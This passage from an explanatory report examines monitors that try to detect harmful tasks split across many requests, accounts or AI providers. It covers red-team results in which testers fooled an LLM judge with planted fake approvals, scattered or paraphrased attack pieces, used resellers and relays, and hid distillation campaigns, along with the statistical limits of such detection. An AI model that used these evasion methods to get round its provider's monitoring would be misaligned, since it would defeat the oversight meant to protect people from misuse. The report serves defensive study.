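The last step happens only when the current conversation scores high but not high enough for an outright refusal, or when several conversations in the cluster, from different sessions, have moderate scores that add up to more than a set threshold. For example, five scores of 0.4 on similar work could trigger a review, even though one might not. Everything else goes through after the ordinary monitor's check.

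Comparing a request with a summary of each cluster takes far less computation than comparing it with every past conversation. For about 99% of requests, the delay was close to that of the ordinary monitor alone, while the remaining 1% waited for the language model.

The team tested the system by hiding distributed attacks in recorded conversations from coding agents and web assistants. Both the new monitor and the ordinary one used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

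| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Comparing accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Comparing accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

An attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any of its requests. In the larger crowd, the monitor that compares accounts caught about 11 percentage points more attacks than the ordinary monitor at the same rate of wrong refusals. To catch 85% of attacks there, it had to refuse 4.30% of harmless conversations, compared with 9.01% for the ordinary monitor.

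It also caught attacks earlier. The team counted how many harmful steps an attacker completed before the first refusal, treating a missed attack as one that ran to its end. At the 99th percentile, near the worst case, the number fell about 30%, from 37.2 steps with the ordinary monitor to 25.4. The two settings also differed in how many attacks they caught, so some of the improvement comes from missing fewer of them.

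Brown and colleagues say that the approach works only when the pieces leave repeated, related evidence. The workers in a hacking attack often examine the same system and files, so their conversations resemble one another even after the supervisor disguises the goal. The speculator's three questions don't resemble one another in this way. They would probably end up in three different clusters, each full of honest people's low-scoring questions, and the language model would never read them together.

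### Two months of attempts to break it

Six people then spent two months trying to get past successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user identities. They knew how the monitor worked, and a dashboard showed them each request's suspicion score and cluster, so they could see much more than a real attacker would. They could also open new sessions and clear the monitor's records whenever they wanted.

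The team found two weaknesses in the monitor. First, superficial changes, such as renamed files or different vocabulary, could scatter one attack over several neighbouring clusters and delay the review, so the team had the monitor consult a group of related clusters for each request. Second, ambiguous conversations stayed in a cluster's records too long and made later harmless requests from honest users look like part of a campaign. The final version removes duplicates and passes on only the most suspicious conversations.

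Some testers tried to deceive the language model directly by planting fake approvals in their conversations. The monitor caught 528 of 644 such sessions, or 82%. For attacks spread over many accounts, it flagged requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions.

The same was true of ordinary jailbreaks, which surprised the team. People who develop a jailbreak try many similar variants of it, often under new identities, so a monitor that compares accounts can collect evidence from their failed attempts. This may turn out to be the monitor's most dependable use, because the pieces of a well-designed mosaic attack don't have to resemble one another.

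Brown and colleagues conclude that the monitor helps against distributed misuse but doesn't solve it. Someone who tries hard enough to disguise the pieces can still finish part of a task.

### How many honest users a monitor stops

The number of people affected by a 1.47% false-positive rate depends on how many harmless conversations there are. In the larger test, 272 harmful conversations were hidden among 27,200 harmless ones, so the monitor would have wrongly refused about 400. Even if it had stopped all 272 harmful conversations, about 60% of those it stopped would have been harmless. In a million harmless conversations, it would wrongly refuse 14,700.

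Real attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred. Let π be the share of conversations that are harmful, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. The share of flags that are correct is

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful and the 65.8% recall applied to single conversations, the monitor would catch about 66 of the 100 harmful conversations in every million. It would also flag about 14,700 harmless ones, so roughly one flag in 225 would be correct.

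For half the flags to be correct at that recall, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.0066%, more than 200 times lower. Even at 0.05%, the rate at which Anthropic's newest classifiers flag real traffic, a million conversations would produce about 500 false alarms alongside the 66 detected attacks.

The monitor's escalation step is a closer check, in which a language model reads the related evidence. The 14,700 are the harmless conversations the monitor would still refuse after that check, or after the ordinary monitor had given them a very high score. Instead of refusing them, a provider could check them further or ask for more information about the user.

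The rates from different studies are also hard to compare directly, because TwinGate's 0.2% is a share of requests and the 1.47% is a share of conversations. If a conversation contains ten requests and each has an independent 0.2% chance of being wrongly refused, about 2% of harmless conversations will include at least one wrong refusal. The two systems may therefore inconvenience a similar share of people, even though one rate is about seven times the other.

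### Identity, traffic and attackers who adapt

The six approaches make very different assumptions about what the provider knows.

| Approach | What links the pieces | Harmless traffic in the test | How the attacker adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer of suspicious prompts | One stable account | Pieces of permitted WMDP questions | Added harmless filler, which raised false alarms |
| Magnet | One user identity | Real chats and failed attacks | Added harmless sessions and copies, but did not switch accounts |
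| FragBench's detector | Shared sessions, files and similar commands | Records written by a model | Reworded pieces to pass a per-query judge |
| Liao and colleagues' retriever | Similar purpose, in a store of past requests | Harmless split tasks, and real chats in one retrieval test | Paraphrased the pieces |
| TwinGate | Similar purpose, with no identity | Public sets of questions and split tasks | Paraphrased, hid pieces in harmless text and exploited the model's exact numbers |
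| Monitor that compares accounts | Similar conversations from any account | Recorded agent and web conversations | Six people with full access for two months |

Approaches that need a stable account are the easiest to evade, because opening another account removes the link. They are also the only ones in the table that could collect the speculator's three answers even if the answers don't look alike. Magnet could do so if someone had written the checklist. Approaches that work across accounts depend on the pieces resembling each other in wording, in purpose as a trained model represents it, or in the system under attack.

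The monitors also weren't tested equally hard against attackers who adapt. FragBench's rewriter tried to get past a different safeguard from the one the team was proposing. Attackers targeted the account-comparing monitor directly and found weaknesses that its designers then had to repair. Results from a detector that nobody has tried to evade should count for less, even when its scores are higher. None of these systems can collect pieces that an attacker gets from another company or through a relay that mixes many people's requests.

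In their later paper on identities that a provider can't link, Sun and colleagues designed a test of what a monitor can infer from text alone. They adapted the clustering method of the account-comparing monitor and kept the stream of requests the same while changing who sent them. The requests in a cluster come either from a group of people who pool their answers or from strangers who don't.

The haulier and the welder are a small example of this because their questions look the same whether they are partners or strangers. A monitor that receives only the text must treat both cases the same way, so it either lets partners narrow down the site or refuses to tell an honest welder about jobs.

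## What monitoring cannot see, and what it costs

A monitor can connect only the requests that reach it. If a speculator looked up the ports elsewhere and asked an open model at home about welders, the factory company's monitor would have only one ordinary question about electricity to examine, even if it never made a mistake.

### Pieces that never reach one observer

Suppose three AI companies each run a faultless version of Magnet, the detector that checks off which pieces of a task a user has collected, and each flags anyone who reaches two-thirds of the checklist. If the task has six pieces, an attacker can get two from each company and never exceed one-third of any company's checklist. The companies could lower the threshold to two pieces, but they would then flag everyone who wants two pieces for an ordinary reason.

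An attacker with a good open model needs the guarded model only for the hardest pieces, and there may be just one. Keeping records can't reveal a pattern in a single request, so the provider must decide whether to answer based on that request alone. The provider also can't see pieces the attacker finds with a search engine, but it couldn't have withheld those.

Resellers cause a different problem. They open accounts with an AI company and sell access to other people, so the company receives the text of each request but not the customer's identity. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one such network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its customers' requests together. If the speculator bought access this way, the three questions could arrive through three accounts that also carried other customers' requests. A checklist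 kept for one of those accounts would combine what different people had collected, so it could both miss the speculator and raise an alarm over a combination that no single person had collected.

### What the requests alone can reveal

The traffic that does arrive may still contain signs of coordination. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) studies how useful these signs are for detecting someone who copies a model by training another one on its answers. Khilar assumes that the copier has spread the requests over many accounts and hidden every other link between them, such as payment cards and network addresses. Each week, the provider tries to detect any group of accounts working together, while raising a false alarm in at most 1% of weeks that have no such group.

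The difficulty is that honest users also act in groups. A homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same problems, and a company's software may send similar requests from several accounts. Let π be the chance that a harmless group appears in a given week whose requests follow exactly the same probability distribution as the campaign's, and let α be the false-alarm rate. Khilar proves that no test can then catch the campaign in more than a share

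α / π

of weeks. A week with the campaign looks statistically the same as a harmless week that happens to contain the matching group, so any test must raise the alarm equally often in both. Suppose such a group appears in one week out of ten. A test that raised the alarm in half of those weeks would already produce false alarms in 5% of harmless weeks. To stay within 1%, it can raise the alarm in at most a tenth of them, so it catches the campaign at most a tenth of the time.

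The proof assumes that the match is exact and that the group's requests are independent of everyone else's that week. If the campaign differs even slightly from harmless groups, evidence builds up. The average wait is then about ln(1/α) / D weeks, where α is the false-alarm rate and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the detector's weekly scores with and without a campaign. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a divergence of 0.5 means waiting about nine weeks, and 0.05 means about 92. The detector can therefore help catch a company that copies a model for years, but not a speculator who finishes in an afternoon.

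Khilar tested several detectors on real ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, treating each internet address as an account and adding invented campaigns run from 50 accounts. The most robust detector looked for accounts whose requests differed from normal traffic in the same direction. The table gives its results on 17 weeks of conversations that Khilar had set aside while designing it, where its false-alarm rate was about 2%.

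| What the accounts sent | Weeks in which the detector caught it |
|---|---|
| Mathematics questions from a training dataset | 100% |
| The same, with half the requests replaced by ordinary users' prompts | 57% |
| Ordinary users' prompts, with mathematics over-represented | 4% |
| Random prompts from ordinary users | 0% |
| A harmless team running a standard mathematics test from ten accounts | 100% |
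| The same harmless test from three accounts | 34% |

Detectors that judged each account separately caught almost none of these campaigns. However, avoiding detection made the collected answers less useful for training. A small model gained 10.4 points on a mathematics test when trained on answers from the detectable campaign, but only 4.4 when trained on answers from the best campaign that avoided every detector. Khilar measured this with one small model and one test, so the ratio may not hold for others.

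The results also come from small groups of accounts. The 50 accounts made up at least 14% of those monitored, but they would be only 0.05% of 100,000. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught much while keeping false alarms low. A campaign that started small and grew slowly was also hard to detect, because the detector learned to treat it as normal traffic.

### Two real campaigns

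Two campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 lie at opposite ends of this range. Anthropic attributes one, of more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. At its peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 800 each, and every request contained the same instruction. A monitor could detect this with little need to compare accounts. Stopping the campaign was harder, because when Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another.

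The other campaign was a relay. Anthropic says that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, silently forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers. Over ten days it sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, about six per account per day. The requests came from real users, so if the relay passed them on unchanged, no test of the text alone could separate those accounts from honest ones. Khilar calls this an assumption, since a relay that forwards only the valuable requests might stand out, and didn't simulate one.

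Anthropic did find the relay, and says it uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to identify accounts that belong to reselling networks. Khilar's assumption that every other link has failed is therefore a worst case. Metadata can also make comparing requests more effective. In a test under favourable conditions, once metadata had exposed 30% of a campaign's accounts, comparing requests identified nearly all of the others.

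Khilar proposes that a provider slow down a suspicious group in randomly chosen weeks and check whether its work moves to other accounts. Because the weeks are random, harmless changes in traffic can't produce a false signal. In simulations, the test caught every campaign that moved its work. But it also raised the alarm 82% to 98% of the time for a simulated harmless team whose software switched to a backup account whenever one slowed down. The test takes about three months, and honest customers in the group get worse service in the meantime.

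### From copying a model to assembling a forbidden result

The limit on detection also applies directly to mosaic attacks, and is stricter there. Strangers ask the factory's chatbot about power, ports and jobs every week. If their questions follow the same distribution as those from the speculator's three accounts, π is close to 1, and a test with a 1% false-alarm rate catches the speculator about 1% of the time.

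The relay problem carries over too, but the protection that comes from volume doesn't. Khilar calculates how many extra useful requests a copier could slip past an ideal monitor that already knew which accounts to watch. If a share p of ordinary requests is useful to the copier, and the accounts send n requests in total, the number is about

√(2p(1 − p) n ln(1/α))

When 1.48% of ordinary requests are useful, this allows about 51 extra requests over a twelve-week campaign at 1,640 requests a week. For someone copying a model, 51 answers are almost useless. But the speculator needs only three, and the agent tasks in DecompBench took about six pieces each.

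Mosaic attacks are in some ways easier to defend against than attempts to copy a model's general ability. A monitor for mosaic attacks can check progress towards a known forbidden output, as Magnet does, whereas copying involves no particular forbidden output. A copier also keeps the benefit of every answer collected before a ban, but someone assembling a single result may have little to show until the last piece arrives, so even a late refusal can prevent the harm.

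### Honest groups that look like campaigns

The harmless mathematics test in Khilar's table shows whom closer monitoring would burden. Researchers who evaluate AI models send many similar requests from several accounts, and a detector that looks for coordination can't distinguish them from people copying the model. Researchers who study misuse also ask questions whose content resembles an attacker's.

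Flagging them may still be justified, because an alarm needn't lead to a ban. In Khilar's earlier tests, when one of the detectors raised an alarm, at least 94% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, so a human reviewer would have had a short and useful list. Reviewers could quickly clear a known research team, but a small team or a student without an institution would find it harder to prove they had no hidden purpose and may lose access. Khilar recommends that providers act only after a person has reviewed the case.

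### Keeping and reading people's histories

Monitoring across sessions requires the provider to keep some data from earlier ones. Anthropic says in its policy on "Covered Models", which include Fable 5 and Mythos 5, that some misuse becomes detectable only across many requests, so the safeguards need "a retained window of usage data". The default window is 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*, customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, under which the company doesn't store their prompts and answers, can't use these models unless they turn retention on or Anthropic has expressly exempted them.

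A thirty-day window is long enough to connect pieces that someone requests within a week, but a speculator who asks one question every five weeks never has two in the window. The monitor could delete the conversations and keep a short checklist for longer. This would expose less about the user, although a note that someone has collected two parts of something dangerous is itself sensitive.

Many businesses objected to the policy, and hospitals and banks may have legal reasons to object. OpenAI took the opposite approach in August 2026. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *OpenAI Unveils Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models, Previews Privacy-Preserving Safety System*, reports that eligible API customers could use OpenAI's frontier models without data retention, and that the company was preparing a system to identify patterns of misuse without exposing what customers wrote.

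Anthropic softened its data retention rule in September. According to Anthropic, only eligible organisations can use Fable without retention, for their own internal business applications and for a limited time, so CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* makes the change sound broader than it was. The exemption is meant to last until they move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets a customer keep the monitoring data in cloud storage it controls. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that a public beta opened in November.

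Restricting the exemption to internal applications makes some sense, since anonymous members of the public can't use them, but it doesn't protect against dishonest employees, the kind of attacker DecompBench represents best. When the customer controls storage, it is also harder to compare its requests with those of other customers, unless it passes some summary back to the provider.

Stored conversations can also leak. McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, reports that the security company Dragos sent nearly 2 million bait prompts to AI services. Some contained keys to cloud accounts, and within hours somebody was trying to use them. Dragos traced the thefts to three AI providers, and McDaniel concludes that zero retention is "a promise, not a control". McDaniel's employer benefits from this conclusion because it sells software that keeps passwords out of prompts. Still, the finding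 gives providers a reason to keep less data and customers a reason to doubt assurances that a provider keeps none.

Retention rules may even reduce what providers can monitor. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) reports that companies increasingly want guaranteed control of their data and are turning to open models. Outside monitors cannot see requests that move to a company's own computers.

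Reading users' histories also exposes private information about people who never agreed to have it read. When Anthropic investigated Moonshot's relay, it found surveillance footage of one person and an engineer's working passwords, sent by users who thought they were talking to Kimi. But without that investigation, nobody outside Moonshot would have known that the company was passing on its customers' secrets.

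A monitor that compares accounts can itself leak information, a risk Khilar mentions briefly. Suppose the factory's system refuses the question about welders whenever someone, on any account, has recently asked about power and ports. A second speculator who gets that refusal learns that a rival is already at work.

### Analysis that hides individuals

Some systems try to find patterns without anyone reading the conversations. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, has a model summarise each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and groups similar summaries together. Analysts receive descriptions of groups above a minimum size. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the company's rules.

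Monitoring that requires a minimum group size is much better at detecting a spam network than at detecting three questions about a factory, which would be scattered among large groups about energy, shipping and jobs. Clio relies on summaries and group sizes, not differential privacy, but the mathematics of differential privacy shows why the problem is general. If an alarm is ε-differentially private with respect to each account's whole history, adding the attacker's account can multiply the chance of an alarm by at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1 and a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of an alarm with the attacker present is at most about 1.1%.

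For a campaign of k accounts, the factor is e^(kε). Ten accounts raise the limit to 2.7%, and with 50 accounts it exceeds 100% and no longer restricts anything. Strong privacy therefore allows a provider to find large campaigns, but not one patient person. A provider could use privacy-preserving analysis to decide where to look and then read a few histories under strict rules, but the people whose histories it reads would still lose their privacy.

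### Checking who is asking

Identity checks weaken two premises of the mosaic argument. They let the policy on a piece vary by person, and they make it harder to open another account, which helps a monitor gather one person's requests.

Anthropic limits Mythos 5 to approved partners. It can also require proof of identity from accounts that show signs of abuse, such as reselling access or connecting from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. In February 2026 the company tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the account types that fraudsters used most.

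*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a proposal from the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity programme to apply the same idea to specialised biological AI tools, with stricter limits on access to the riskier ones.

The evidence that vetting works is limited but encouraging. Anthropic has reported many attempts to distill its generally available models but none to distill its Mythos models. This may only mean that vetting kept outsiders out, as intended, or that those who got in were careful.

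Checks on ordinary accounts are much weaker. The networks behind the copying campaigns used false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen API keys. In one hacking case in Anthropic's September report, a criminal spent about three weeks using a key stolen from a company, so the account holder was a legitimate business. Anthropic also says that the Chinese company MiniMax set up a shell company, with no obvious connection to itself, to resell access to American models. Checking that the shell company existed wouldn't have revealed who controlled it.

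### Sharing signals between companies

If companies pooled what they know, spreading pieces over several providers would be less effective, because monitors could use evidence from other companies instead of judging each exchange alone.

The main arrangement in force is a voluntary agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may share information about weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as suspected attackers and their methods; and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use it only for safety and security.

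The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and have used their information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity.

These categories let one company warn the others about a splitting technique or a known attacker. They don't obviously cover an ordinary customer's question about ports, and it would be alarming if they did, because six companies exchanging every customer's harmless questions would make the retention problem much worse. Companies will therefore probably use sharing to follow up on an attacker whom one of them has already identified.

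After Anthropic uncovered the dating-app operation that used Claude to play thousands of invented people, it shared its findings with other AI companies, whose models had handled images and other parts of the work. Anthropic also relied on partners who had observed the same behaviour to attribute some copying campaigns. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies now use the Forum to detect such campaigns.

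The agreement is new, and the Forum acknowledges that companies will share less if they fear legal liability, penalties from regulators or losing a competitive advantage. The agreement also leaves out most makers of open models, although the Forum plans to invite other leading companies.

Governments have begun to help. In a memo, the White House promised to share information about copying campaigns with companies and help them coordinate, though the national-security site Lawfare found the specific commitments underwhelming. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory accusing Chinese companies of industrial-scale copying. These efforts all concern the theft of models, which the companies being copied have a strong commercial reason to prevent. Nobody has published evidence that sharing information has stopped a person from assembling one dangerous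 answer from several companies' models.

### Refusing the pieces that matter most

A provider can also refuse a piece that attackers can't replace and few honest people need. The policy stays useful, and the provider needs no records of users' past requests.

A case in Anthropic's September report shows the effect and its limits. Z.ai, the maker of the GLM models, tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities. Fable's safeguards degraded the results, and Z.ai gave up on it. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged their safeguards weaker.

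The refusals therefore protected Fable's abilities but moved the problem elsewhere. The Forum's shared guidance on dual-use prompts could narrow the gaps between its members, but a piece that all six refused would still be available from any open model able to supply it. Agreement would also spread each company's mistakes, since a biologist whose legitimate question was refused could no longer try a competitor.

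### Removing the knowledge

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, either by filtering the training data or by "unlearning" it afterwards. The model then has no good answer to give, even if the policy permits the question. This requires no surveillance, and an attacker can't get round it by rewording a request or opening another account. It also offers some protection to open models, for which every other defence discussed here fails.

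Removing knowledge from a model seems to work best when the knowledge is narrow and comes from specialised data. Excluding viral proteins from the training data for ESM3, a model that generates proteins, noticeably reduced its performance. The pieces of a mosaic attack are usually ordinary facts that many honest people use, which is probably why decomposition still worked on the unlearned model that Glukhov and colleagues tested.

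A model's general ability may be enough to bring back some of the removed knowledge. Anthropic found that a model distilled from a leading one can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the training exchanges contain little about those subjects. An agent with web access can look up a missing fact, and someone who downloads an open model can retrain it on the material its developer removed. Retraining requires the data and enough skill to use it, so removal can still delay people who lack either.
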